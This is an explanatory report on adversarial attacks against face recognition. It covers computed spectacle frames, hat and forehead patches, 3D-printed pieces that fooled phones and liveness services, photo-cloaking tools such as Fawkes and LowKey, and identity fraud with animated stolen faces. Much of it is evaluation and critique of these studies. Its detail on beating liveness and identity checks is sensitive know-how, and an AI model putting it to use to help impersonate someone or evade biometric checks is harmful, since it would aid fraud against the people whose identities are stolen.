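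Adding more checks helps only if they fail on different pictures. Suppose three filters each miss 80% of altered pictures. If their errors are independent, 51% of the pictures get past all three (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), but if the filters use the same encoder, the figure could stay near 80%. In the tests, the same kind of change fooled nudity detectors, chatbots and image search engines, which suggests that their errors overlap considerably. User reports do not depend on an encoder, and a person who reviews the picture will see what it shows.

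## Printed glasses, patches and make-up against face recognition cameras

Researchers who attack an image filter can set every pixel of the file they send, but someone standing in front of a camera controls only their own appearance, unless they can also inject a false picture. Light, distance and the angle of the head also change the image before it reaches the model. Researchers have still fooled face recognition, in a few cases on phones and entry systems already on the market, by wearing printed patterns that they had computed. Outside research, the better-known ways of avoiding cameras are masks, make-up and umbrellas, which need no computed pattern.

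### Printed spectacle frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed computed patterns on glossy paper and stuck them to ordinary spectacle frames. Each print cost about 22 cents, and the calculation could take about 4.4 hours on a laptop.

Three of the researchers wore the frames. The team had full access to the two networks it attacked, and had retrained one to recognise 10 people and the other 143, including the three wearers. The photographs were taken in a windowless room at a fixed distance, and the wearers kept neutral expressions and moved their heads only slightly.

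All three people dodged recognition in 80% to 100% of photographs. One man could not dodge the smaller network at all until the researchers enlarged his glasses frames from about 6% to 10% of the picture. Success at impersonation depended heavily on who was imitating whom.

| Wearer and target | People the network knew | Success, no threshold | Success, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man as Milla Jovovich | 10 | 88% | 48% |
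| Woman as the second man | 10 | 88% | 75% |
| Second man as Clive Owen | 10 | 16% | 0% |
| First man as John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| Woman as Colin Powell | 143 | 16% | 0% |
| Second man as Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

Without a threshold, each network always returns someone on its list, so an impersonation succeeds if the target scores higher than everyone else on it. The last column gives results with a threshold, which is closer to how a phone or a watchlist camera works. The researchers set the thresholds so that each network still accepted about 92% of genuine photographs.

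They also attacked Face++, a commercial service, after training it on the same ten people. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, with an average of 25 to 134 queries each. But they only edited image files and never put the glasses in front of a camera. Nextgov's *All it Takes to Steal Your Face* (2016) nevertheless reported "the same success" against software that Alibaba was promoting for payments by smile, presumably meaning Face++. For dodging, randomly coloured glasses worked immediately on several pictures, without any optimisation.

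### What printing and wearing cost the attacker

When Sharif and colleagues altered whole faces digitally, an average change of 1.7 per pixel was enough, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9, which would swamp such a subtle change. They therefore confined the pattern to the frames, where it could be much stronger, and looked for a pattern *r* that solves

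$$\min_{r}\; \sum_{x \in X} L(x+r,\,t) \;+\; \kappa_1\,\mathrm{TV}(r) \;+\; \kappa_2\,\mathrm{NPS}(r)$$

Here *L* is the loss for the target person *t*, and κ₁ and κ₂ set how much the two extra terms count.

- The sum runs over a set *X* of photographs of the attacker, about 30 in practice, so that one pattern works for slightly different poses. The researchers also moved and rotated the frames a little at every step.
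- TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low makes the pattern smooth, because cameras rarely capture very sharp differences accurately.
- NPS, the non-printability score, is low when the colours are close to ones the printer can produce.

The four-pixel toy filter shows why these terms weaken an attack. Darkening pixels 1 and 3 and brightening pixels 2 and 4 lowered its score from 0.6 to −0.2. Now suppose a sticker makes these changes but slips sideways by one pixel, so that each part acts on the next pixel and the last part falls off the edge.

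| Sticker | Score in the right place | Score after slipping |
|---|---|---|
| Computed for one exact position | −0.2 (passes) | 1.2 (blocked) |
| Computed for both positions together | 0.4 (blocked) | 0.2 (blocked) |

Once the first sticker slips, the attacker is worse off than with no sticker. The second sticker brightens all four pixels, which helps in both positions but not enough in either. The attacker would need a stronger pattern to get through, and people are more likely to notice a stronger pattern.

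Requiring a smooth pattern also weakens the attack, because the best pattern for this filter alternates between darker and brighter. A limited range of colours can weaken it too. If the printer cannot produce the shade needed for pixel 2, the attacker loses 0.3 of the 0.8 reduction, and the score falls only to 0.1.

Restricting the patterns an attack can use may improve its results, because the search has fewer patterns to try. In theory, a perfect search would never do better on the model under attack with a restriction than without one, but real searches are imperfect. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with a grey patch than a coloured one (81% against 70% in a digital test). *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) leaves out the term for printable colours because it made no difference.

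### Hats, foreheads and a reflected face

Two later attacks replaced the glasses with a sticker on a hat and a patch on the forehead. The newest attack, from *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026), uses a pane of glass to reflect another person's face over the attacker's own.

| Attack | Model and access | People | Light and pose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacle frames, 2016 | Two retrained research networks, white-box | 3 | Windowless room, slight head movements | Dodging 80–100%, impersonation 16–100% without a threshold |
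| Hat sticker, 2019 | ArcFace, white-box | 10, with 4 retested in varied conditions | Even light and full face, then 8 head positions and 3 kinds of light | Similarity of 0.2 or less for 9 of 10 people |
| Forehead patch, 2025 | ArcFace, similarity scores only, then transfer to FaceNet | 10 | Walking towards the camera, indoors and in daylight, head turns within 15 degrees | Misidentified in 63–72% of frames by ArcFace, 92–99% by FaceNet |
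| Reflected face, 2026 | Five public models, no access | None (100 faces on a laptop screen) | Strong daylight indoors, camera less than a metre away | 0.6–33% of frames accepted as someone else |

Komkov and Petiushko gave no success rate, because it depends on the similarity threshold the operator sets. They report that suitable thresholds for ArcFace, a widely used public model, range from 0.328 to 0.823. A similarity of 0.2 is below all of these, so the sticker would have worked on nearly everyone in the first test. In the second test, it worked less well when people leaned back, because less of the sticker was visible. The attackers had to pull the hat down to their eyes and compute a separate sticker for each person. The stickers also had less effect on other models.

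*Adversarial Mask* (2021) used one design, printed on a fabric face mask, for all wearers instead of a separate pattern for each. Kaznacheev and colleagues cite the mask as reducing identification to about 3% in a CCTV test.

Their own forehead patch needs even less access to the model. The search adds blurry grey spots one at a time and keeps those that most reduce ArcFace's similarity score. It takes 10,000 to 20,000 queries, but an attacker can run them on their own copy of ArcFace. Nearly all of the drop in similarity comes from the strip just above the eyebrows, and the hat stickers also tended to look like raised eyebrows.

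The higher success rate on FaceNet, which the search never queried, may partly reflect how easy FaceNet is to fool without any computation, rather than how well the attack transfers. In a digital test, covering the forehead with a piece of someone else's forehead defeated FaceNet 68% of the time and ArcFace only 6%. The computed patch defeated FaceNet 86% of the time and ArcFace 81%, so computation added 18 percentage points on FaceNet and 75 on ArcFace.

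The paper reports physical test results in outdoor daylight but describes the test conditions as "controlled indoor" in its limitations. It also gives no physical-test error rate for the same ten people without a patch, and the researchers did not test a commercial system.

Success in 65% of frames would probably not be enough to evade a watchlist camera, which may need only one good frame to find a match. If frames were independent, a 65% chance of evading recognition in each would give about a 1% chance of evading it in all ten of ten frames (0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.013). Neighbouring frames are very similar, so the real chance is higher, but the rate per frame still overstates how well the patch protects its wearer. Repeated frames help an impersonator at a door, because one accepted frame may be enough.

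Fitzsimmons and Czajka adapted Pepper's Ghost, a 19th-century stage illusion, by placing an angled sheet of glass in front of the camera to reflect a face shown on a tablet. This is a presentation attack with no computed pattern, although the researchers describe it in the language of adversarial optimisation.

Their highest figure, 33% on ArcFace, was measured at a threshold loose enough to accept 5% of comparisons between strangers. At a 1% false accept rate, it fell to 14%. Most of the ArcFace matches were to a third person, neither the attacker nor the face in the reflection. At the looser threshold, the five models accepted the attacker as the intended victim in only 0.5% to 9% of frames.

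The claim that the illusion also defeats liveness checks is weaker still. The researchers used pictures on a laptop screen in place of living attackers, and the three detectors accepted 90% to 95% of those frames as live without the reflection and 80% to 96% with it. A detector that accepts a laptop screen as a live person would also accept a screen showing the victim, so an attacker would not need the glass.

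### Tests on phones and entry systems

The strongest published results on real products come from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*. The researchers used surrogate models to design 3D-printed pieces meant to make a face recognition system identify the wearer as someone else. Volunteers wore the pieces over the eyes and nose. The researchers photographed them under natural light and tested the pieces on two phones and two entry systems with several sensors each.

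One device accepted 23 of 50 impersonation attempts. The other three accepted 6, 7 and 3 out of 10 attempts each. With so few attempts, the true rate for the device that accepted 3 could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The researchers withheld the manufacturers' names, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

The pieces also passed four commercial liveness services in 41 to 48 of 50 tests. Depth and infrared sensors can easily detect flat prints, whereas a 3D piece has a realistic shape. By contrast, *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) describes attacks on face recognition as less practical against complete systems, because liveness models detect many of them. Both findings may hold, since most attacks in the literature are flat or purely digital.

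Each piece started as a model of the victim's own features, which the optimisation then altered. In a digital test on a commercial service, starting from the victim's features instead of random noise raised the success rate from 45% to 85%. The main results do not include an unaltered 3D print of the victim's eyes and nose, so it is unclear how much the optimisation added to the effect of wearing a copy of those features.

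RealAI, a company with roots at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made a more famous claim in January 2021. It said it had unlocked 19 Android phones within 15 minutes using printed glasses made from a photograph of the target (Kang, 2021, *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*). The twentieth phone tested, an iPhone 11, stayed locked. RealAI also said it had passed face checks in government and financial apps and opened a bank account in the phone owner's name.

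Kang mentions no independent check, number of attempts or list of phone models. BestHub's *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses*, a condensed repost, adds that all the phones had the same face enrolled. If so, the 19 successes may come from a single pair of faces that happened to suit the attack. Success varied in this way in 2016, when some impersonations worked every time and others hardly ever. The 2023 results make the claim more plausible but do not confirm it independently, because that paper lists RealAI among its affiliations.

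The claim also lacks a comparison with a plain photograph. Android Authority's *Face unlock easily defeated with photo in over 30 smartphone models* (2019) reported that a good photograph of the owner unlocked 42 of 110 phones in tests by the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond. The British consumer group Which? later fooled phones from seven brands with a printed picture, according to its press release *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*. In *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, Speight writes for Which? that many new phones still have this weakness, but that iPhones, recent Google Pixels and a few "Pro" Android models do not.

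If a photograph of the owner would also have unlocked RealAI's 19 phones, unlocking them with the glasses proves little about adversarial examples. A useful test would try the glasses and a photograph on the same phones and report how often each worked. The security firm IOActive (2025) reports how often spoofs work in its tests of phones with single-lens selfie cameras, using the spoof acceptance rate from Google's Android rules.

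All these product tests belong in the second grade of evidence. They show that computed patterns can sometimes fool equipment on sale, but a thief with a stolen phone may be able to unlock it with just a photograph of its owner.

### Make-up, clothing and protests

People who want to avoid being recognized by a camera can stop the software from detecting their face, or from matching the detected face to a stored one. Avoiding detection helps someone walking past a watchlist camera, but not someone who needs a face recognition gate to open.

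Sharif and colleagues suggest that avoiding detection may also work on more systems, because detectors depend less on the particular people in the training data. Avoiding detection also prevents a false match from casting suspicion on someone else. They tested the idea on the Viola-Jones detector, then the most widely used, which runs many small windows of a picture through a series of simple tests and rejects any window that fails one. Computed changes to the face made the detector miss 19 of 20 people. When the researchers also digitally added accessories such as a blond wig or a winter hat, it missed all 20 with much smaller computed changes. They did not try either version in front of a camera.

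Anti-recognition make-up also began with Viola-Jones. The artist Adam Harvey studied how the detector worked and designed hairstyles and face paint by hand to defeat it. This is obfuscation by the definitions used for images. Success against Viola-Jones is little evidence that a design would work against modern detectors, which are neural networks trained on many kinds of faces.

Another system, by Feng and Prabhakaran, was meant to prevent matching. It divided a face into seven parts, found those that differed most from the average and suggested painting or covering them. It computed these suggestions from measurements of the face, not by searching for a pattern that a particular model would misclassify. According to Sharif and colleagues, its designers tested it on recognition methods that were already out of date by 2016, and neither system was meant to be inconspicuous. Heavy face paint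 might prevent face recognition but still attract a guard's attention.

Clothing has a more basic limitation, because a pattern on a jumper falls outside the cropped face that recognition software compares. The pattern might interfere with a face detector, or hide the wearer from software that detects whole people, which researchers have also attacked with computed patches. But a garment that defeats a person detector could still leave the face recognisable to another camera.

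The effect of special glasses depends on the camera. Yamada and colleagues built glasses with near-infrared lights, which people cannot see but many camera sensors can. The lights add enough noise to the picture to prevent face detection, but the glasses are conspicuous. Lenses that instead block or reflect infrared should matter mainly on cameras that use infrared to see the face. Cohen and Sharif write in *Accessorize in the Dark* that such systems are common in access control. On an ordinary colour camera, a clear lens that blocks only infrared would leave the eyes visible.

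At protests, most famously in Hong Kong in 2019, people have used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras. An umbrella hides the whole face and a laser can dazzle the camera's sensor, so neither depends on a weakness in the recognition model. A mask leaves the eyes and forehead visible, which may be enough for a match. *Adversarial Mask* notes that recognition models continued to perform well when medical masks became common during the COVID-19 pandemic.

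It is hard to tell from a protest whether any of this defeated face recognition, because the police may not have run the software on the footage, and a protester may escape identification for many other reasons. A fair test would be to film the same people with and without the disguise and search for both sets of faces in the same database.

None of these papers, product tests and news reports describes anyone outside a research team wearing a computed pattern to defeat a working camera, but they are not based on police or court records, so a case known only to investigators would not appear in them. Such a case could leave better evidence than an altered image file, which can pass unnoticed. Police who arrest someone wearing printed glasses can keep them and test whether the pattern fools the camera better than plain frames do.

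## Photo cloaking tools against face search

Photo cloaking is the clearest case of computed adversarial examples reaching the public. Fawkes, a free program from the University of Chicago, alters photographs before people post them. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) reports that people had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021, and argues that photo cloaking cannot protect people for long. The downloads do not show that anyone posted an altered photograph or that one defeated a search.

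With photo cloaking, the altered picture is in the database, and the person in front of the camera doesn't need a disguise such as printed glasses.

### How Fawkes works

A face search company copies photographs from the web, computes an embedding for each, and compares new pictures with those embeddings. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) alters photographs before people post them, so that the embeddings computed from them are misleading.

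1. The program looks through a public collection of faces for a person whose embeddings are very unlike the user's. In the paper's illustration, the user is the actress Gwyneth Paltrow and the other person is the actor Patrick Dempsey.
2. For each of the user's photographs, it computes a small change that moves the embedding towards one of the other person's pictures.
3. The user posts only the altered photographs.

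The second step looks for a change δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\, \Phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < \rho$$

Here Φ is a face recognition model that computes embeddings, *x* is the user's photograph and *x_T* is the other person's. The limit ρ applies to a measure of how different the original and cloaked photographs look to people, not to the change in each pixel.

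Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and a street camera's photo of Alice has the embedding (8, 2).

| Picture in the database | Embedding | Distance from the camera picture |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, unaltered | (8, 1) | 1.0 |
| Alice, altered by Fawkes | (1, 9) | 9.9 |
| Ben | (6, 4) | 2.8 |

If the database holds Alice's unaltered photograph, the software names Alice. If it holds only the altered one, the software names Ben, or nobody if it accepts only distances below 2. Protecting Alice may therefore harm Ben. Her protection also depends on the database including someone like Ben. Fawkes protected its user 68% of the time when Shan and colleagues trained a model to recognise only two people, compared with over 99% when the model was trained to recognise more than six.

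Shan and colleagues claim that a model trained on the altered photographs misidentifies at least 95% of new, unaltered pictures of the user. They also uploaded 50 altered photographs of one team member to each of three commercial services, then tested whether the service could identify that person in 32 unaltered ones.

| Service | Misidentified, ordinary surrogate | Misidentified, hardened surrogate |
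|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 100% |

The hardened surrogate was a model the researchers trained to resist small computed changes. A change that fools such a model probably has to affect features that other models also use, so it is more likely to fool them too. The results in the last column are impressive, but they are for one person's face.

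Fawkes depends on users controlling most of the photos of them online, but Shan and colleagues acknowledge that friends, employers and news sites post photos too. When half of the photos were unaltered, protection stayed above 80% only if a second, invented identity was used to draw matches away from the user.

### LowKey and the conflicting tests

LowKey, a web tool from the University of Maryland and the US Naval Academy, followed in January 2021. It moves a photograph's embedding as far as possible from the original instead of towards another person's. It computes the change on four models at once and includes face detection and alignment in the calculation. The change must also survive a slight blur, since smoothing can weaken a computed pattern. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (Rosberg, Englund and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple filter for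 fine detail had this effect on software that anonymises faces.

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, tested both tools on photographs of 530 celebrities. They altered the database pictures of 100 of the celebrities, then searched with unaltered pictures of the same people. In the Amazon test, the database also held a million pictures of strangers.

| Photographs in the database | Amazon, correct person first | Amazon, correct person in top 50 | Microsoft, correct person first |
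|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered by Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered by LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The top-50 column matters because police often work through a list of candidates. By that measure, Fawkes made almost no difference.

Microsoft's service misidentified every cloaked picture in the Fawkes team's test, but recognised about three quarters of them in the test by Cherepanova and colleagues. Cherepanova's team had a rival tool to promote, but their test was much larger, and they ran Fawkes at its highest setting with its developers' own code. They criticise the original commercial tests for using a database of only 50 images. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues later found that the first public version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate of only one model, the one it had used as a surrogate. The 500,000 downloads were of that version,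 so most of its users probably got little protection.

### A posted photograph cannot be changed later

Someone who has posted an altered photograph can't switch to a new pattern when the old one stops working, as a wearer of printed glasses can, because a search company may already have copied the photograph. The company can choose its model afterwards and keep changing it for years, while the person's face stays much the same.

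In the example with Alice, if the company switches to a model that gives her altered photograph the embedding (7, 2), the distance from the camera picture becomes 1 and the software identifies her. Altering later photographs better would not help, because the company can ignore them and use the old ones.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two ways a company could exploit this. In each experiment, one of 530 celebrities had altered all their photographs in the database. The researchers averaged the results over 20 different celebrities in that role.

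The first way to defeat cloaking tools is to train a model on their output. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so anyone can run other people's photographs through them. The researchers used pictures of up to 265 celebrities to train a model to give the altered and unaltered versions of a face similar embeddings. Before this training, the model misidentified 55% to 77% of new pictures of people who had used the tools, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards, it was no less accurate on the tools' users than on the average person.

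The other way to defeat cloaking is to wait for a better model. An updated Fawkes, version 1.0 of April 2021, produced a 100% error rate on the model it was designed to fool, but failed against the MagFace model. LowKey still worked on MagFace but had little effect on a recogniser the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model. That recogniser's error rate was 16% for LowKey users, compared with about 8% normally.

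These failures show that the tools' changes to photos did not transfer to unfamiliar models. They do not show that the changes became less effective as models improved, because the models were no newer than the tools. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey.

A separate experiment with everyday photographs tests the effect of time more directly. The researchers computed changes to the pictures using four networks available in 2015, then tested them on later ones. A network from December 2015 classified 8% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 76% of the unaltered ones. A network from October 2020 classified 57% of the altered pictures and 83% of the unaltered ones correctly. Later models resisted much better, but a loss of 26 percentage points is larger than the paper suggests when it describes the old attack as nearly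 ineffective. That description fits better when the right answer only has to be among the model's top five, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

Shan and colleagues claimed in 2020 that their altered photographs would withstand attempts to detect or neutralise them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector on pictures of 25 people, and it found 99.8% of the altered pictures of 20 others, with almost no false alarms. A company could use such a detector to discard the altered photographs and keep any unaltered ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that the police might take an interest in people who try to hide.

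Fawkes 1.0, released in April 2021, addressed the original version's weak transfer to other face recognition models, but it could not change photos that people had already posted. When half of a user's photos were cloaked with the old version and half with the new, the error rate was only 6% for a model that version 1.0 alone had fooled completely.

Even a perfect tool would come too late for most people. A single unaltered photograph in the database greatly reduced the protection, and a company could match faces only against pictures posted before the first cloaking tools existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that only legislation can limit this kind of search.

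The argument doesn't rule out temporary protection. Someone hiding from a stalker this month may not care much whether a better model could find them in two years. But users can't tell whether the protection is working, because the company's model is secret. People who post photos they would otherwise have kept offline, because they trust the tool, may end up easier to find.

### Tests that skip the alignment step

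Researchers have published many more cloaking methods since LowKey, often with reported protection above 90%. In the preprint *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) argue that the usual tests misjudge these methods. They surveyed thirteen methods from 2021 to 2026, mostly by reading the released code. Most of the tests shrink the whole photograph, or a box around the face, to the model's input size, usually 112 × 112 pixels. Deployed systems first align and crop the face, using landmarks such as the eyes. Only one of the thirteen methods, from 2021, was tested this way.

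The researchers scored the same altered photographs with and without alignment, counting a photograph as protected if it did not match the original. Alignment cut the protection rate from 54.8% to 24.4% for a standard gradient method, and from 92.9% to 86.0% for a stronger method that puts more of the change on the face.

The researchers developed the stronger method themselves, and other reviewers were still assessing it. The correction lowers that method's score, so they had no obvious interest in exaggerating the effect. The large drop for the standard method is less certain than it looks, because it depends on how the surrogates process their input. The standard method lost 56% of its protection in the main test, but 36% when the team recomputed the changes with each surrogate's recommended settings.

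The main cause of the loss is resampling, which means calculating new pixels when a picture changes size. Cropping away part of the altered picture accounts for only 4.7 percentage points of the loss with the standard method and 0.4 with the stronger one.

Suppose software shrinks a row of pixels to half its length by keeping every second one, and an attacker has darkened the odd pixels and brightened the even ones. Keeping the odd pixels preserves only the darkening, while starting one pixel later preserves only the brightening, which is the opposite of what the attacker computed. A broad area of darkening would remain in either case.

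Real resizing is more complicated, but the same thing happens. Shrinking a photograph from 256 pixels wide to 112 samples it about every 2.3 pixels, while shrinking the aligned crop, which is about 199 pixels wide, samples it about every 1.8 pixels. When the researchers kept the scale fixed and moved the sampling points by half an output pixel, the standard method lost up to 55.5 points of protection. Their own method, whose changes are mostly broad and smooth, lost at most 3.5 points in that test but was weakened by the change in scale.

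Skipping alignment can also make a method look worse than it is. TIP-IM protected 17.8% of photographs in the usual whole-photograph test and 42.9% after alignment. It was the only method that its developers had tested with alignment, which is closer to real conditions.

### Borrowed thresholds and a measure without them

Ten of the thirteen methods used the same four similarity thresholds, one for each of four common recognition models. Each threshold is supposed to give a false accept rate of 1%. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced the thresholds to code from July 2021 but found no explanation of how they were calculated.

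On aligned faces, the thresholds come close to their target, wrongly matching 0.8% to 2.0% of pairs of different people. On whole photographs, they wrongly match 2.3% to 5.4%. Whole photographs often have similar backgrounds and framing, which raises the similarity scores between different people, so the threshold should be higher.

For the MobileFace model, the inherited threshold is 0.302, but the correct threshold for whole photographs is 0.402. Suppose an altered photograph has a similarity of 0.35 to the original. Under the inherited threshold the two still match, so dodging has failed. Under the corrected threshold they don't match, so it has succeeded. If 0.35 were instead the similarity to somebody the user wanted to impersonate, the attempt would succeed under the inherited threshold but fail under the corrected one. The inherited threshold therefore makes dodging look harder than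 it is and impersonation look easier. When the researchers reran two published impersonation methods with the corrected thresholds, their success rates fell from about 30% to about 14%.

A reader who distrusts the new thresholds too can use a measure that needs none. Let the margin be the threshold minus the similarity between the altered photograph and the original, so that a positive margin means successful dodging. Take these invented figures:

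| | Threshold | Similarity | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Aligned face | 0.25 | 0.32 | −0.07 |

The margin fell by 0.17. But 0.05 of that comes from the lower threshold and would also appear with an unaltered photograph, whose similarity to itself is 1 in both tests. Subtracting it leaves 0.12, which is just the difference between the two similarities. In general,

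$$\Delta\cos = \cos_{\text{whole}} - \cos_{\text{aligned}}$$

where each term is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the altered and the original photograph. A negative value means that the whole-photograph test overstates protection.

Success rates can hide this difference. If a method protects almost nobody, its success rate can barely fall, and if it changes photographs very strongly, most of them stay below the threshold even when its effect weakens substantially. The researchers showed this with the standard method on a smaller set of photographs.

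| Largest change per pixel | Protection, whole photograph | Difference after alignment | Δcos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 3.2% | −2.7 points | −0.030 |
| 16/255 | 59.6% | −22.2 points | −0.037 |
| 32/255 | 96.3% | −5.2 points | −0.028 |

The loss in percentage points varies eightfold, although the underlying shift in similarity hardly changes. The shift is useful for comparing tests, but a user can't work out from it alone how likely a match is, because that also depends on the threshold and on who else is in the database. One of the four models shifted in the opposite direction from the others in most comparisons, and the researchers can only partly explain why.

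### Computing the change through the alignment step

Computed changes survive alignment in a real system much better if the method takes alignment into account while computing them. In the usual calculation, the program resizes the whole photograph, passes it to a surrogate and follows the gradient back to the original pixels. Parlayıcı and colleagues have the program align and crop the face first in about half of the steps. It can still follow the gradient back, because turning and scaling a picture are smooth operations. At each of these steps, it also moves the landmarks slightly at random, so that the change does not depend on one detector's exact estimate.

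The table compares protection with and without this modification. All rows except the first use aligned faces.

| System | Standard method | Standard, modified | Stronger method | Stronger, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four older research models, whole photograph | 54.8% | 68.2% | 92.9% | 95.9% |
| The same four models | 24.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 98.2% |
| Three newer research models | 1.9% | 47.3% | 35.1% | 83.9% |
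| Face++ | 13.1% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 88.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 8% | 54% | 18% | 74% |

On the newer research models, which no method had used as a surrogate, the gain ranged from 24 to 58 points depending on the model and method. On Face++, it was 43 points for the standard method and 27 for the stronger one. The researchers had not designed the standard method, so its gains suggest that the modification would help other methods too.

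LowKey already computed its changes through the alignment step in 2021, as the preprint acknowledges, but most later methods dropped the practice. Parlayıcı and colleagues did not rescore LowKey or Fawkes, so their figures are not direct evidence about either tool.

The commercial results come from only about 100 photographs per service, and the Amazon figures depend heavily on the threshold. They use a similarity score of 80, which Amazon documents as a match, but none of the 300 pairs of different people that the researchers tried scored above 10. If an operator lowered the threshold to 10, the modified methods would protect only 9% and 21% of the altered photographs. Three hundred pairs are too few to tell whether such a low threshold would be workable in a large search.

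The thresholds for the other systems allow a false accept rate of 1%, which would produce about 10,000 false matches in a search of a million faces. A real search would need a stricter threshold, which makes dodging easier, or it would rank the results and let the user choose. The researchers found that their main results held when they compared each altered photograph with up to nine other pictures of the same person. They did not test a search through a large database of different people, which Cherepanova and colleagues had done.

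Cloaking also noticeably degrades the photos. The standard method changed pixels by up to 16/255 and the stronger one by up to 26/255, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found that changes of 8/255 were already obvious in some pictures. People who want attractive profile photos may therefore choose not to use the tool.

Changes computed on the four older models, which date from 2016 to 2019, also protected most photographs from the newer models, so a newer model does not automatically undo an older change. This only partly answers the retraining argument, because none of the newer models had trained on altered photographs. A search company could generate such photographs with a public tool, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did, and the preprint does not test whether the modified methods would still work against a model trained on them.

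### Clearview AI and PimEyes

Clearview AI, the main example of the threat that Fawkes was meant to counter, sells face search to the police and had collected more than three billion photographs from the web by early 2020. PimEyes offers face search to anyone with a browser. The commercial tests of Fawkes, LowKey and the 2026 methods used general recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, so they give only indirect evidence of how well these tools work against Clearview or PimEyes.

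Much of that evidence is discouraging for someone who already has photographs online. Clearview's collection predates Fawkes, and one old, unaltered picture may be enough for a match. Someone with no earlier pictures online has a better chance of avoiding a match, at least until the company changes its model. LowKey's results on Amazon's service, with a million strangers in the database, are the closest of these tests to a real search, but they date from 2021.

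A direct test of PimEyes would be fairly simple. Volunteers with no photographs online could post altered pictures, while a similar group posted unaltered ones. Once PimEyes had indexed both sets, researchers could search for each volunteer with a new, unaltered photograph and repeat the search every few months to see how long any protection lasted.

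## Stolen, synthetic and video-game faces in identity and age checks

An identity thief usually needs face recognition to mistake them for somebody else, whereas someone who cloaks their photographs wants it to fail. Criminals have tried this kind of impersonation with bought photographs in China, blended faces in the Netherlands and live face swaps in Spain. No computed adversarial example appears in the police, court and press accounts of these cases. The Dutch case comes closest to one, because the bank's checks apparently accepted faces that belonged only partly to the right person.

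### The Shanghai tax invoices

Two men surnamed Wu and Zhou bought photographs and personal data on the black market, then animated the faces to nod, blink and open their mouths. They used the videos to pass a government identity check, and issued fake tax invoices through a shell company. This account comes from Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*, which retells Chinese press reports. The Shanghai authorities announced the prosecution in January 2021.

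Accounts of the money differ. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* values the fake invoices at US$76.2 million. Biometric Update writes that the men "allegedly netted" that amount, or 500 million yuan. *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, says they collected $77 million. AVID marks the entry as a case study from MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems.

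The two dollar figures are probably the same sum converted at different rates, since 500 million yuan comes to $76.2 million at 6.56 yuan to the dollar and $77 million at 6.49. More importantly, the men may never have received that sum, because nobody has to pay the amount on an invoice if no sale took place. The customer normally pays a fee for the document and uses it to reduce a tax bill. If the men charged 3% of the face value (an invented figure), they would have earned 15 million yuan, or about $2.3 million. The South China Morning Post's wording is therefore the safest, since the $76.2 million is the face value of the invoices, and the men's takings and the lost tax are both unknown.

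It is also unclear whose camera they hijacked. Biometric Update's description could mean that they interfered with other people's phones, but more likely they used a phone of their own that sent the identity check a prepared video instead of the camera's picture. Black markets sold such phones. *The Living Dead*, a talk by Wang, Luo and Lau (2023) at the Black Hat security conference, lists a device with modified software at $250 and sets of identity photographs at $5.

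AVID files the case under "Adversarial Example". The label is defensible under the broad definition that Gilmer and colleagues use, but it suggests that the men exploited a weakness in the face recognition model, and there is no sign that they did. The photographs showed the people whose identities the men had stolen, so the model matched them correctly. The liveness check probably detected the movements correctly too, but its designers had wrongly assumed that a face that nods on request must belong to a person in front of the camera.

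A computed change would have added little, because the men already had the right faces. It might have helped against software that detects animation, but none of the accounts mentions such software.

### What each kind of attack gets past

A typical remote identity check photographs an identity document, reads its chip if possible, and compares the document's portrait with a selfie, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). Each step tests something different, and an attacker can pass one without affecting the others.

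| Check | What it should establish | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | The document is genuine | A good forgery |
| Face comparison | The selfie and the document show the same person | A picture of the victim, or a forged document with a matching face |
| Presentation attack detection | A live face is in front of the camera | An injected video |
| Injection attack detection | The video comes from the real camera | A mask, print or screen that the real camera films |

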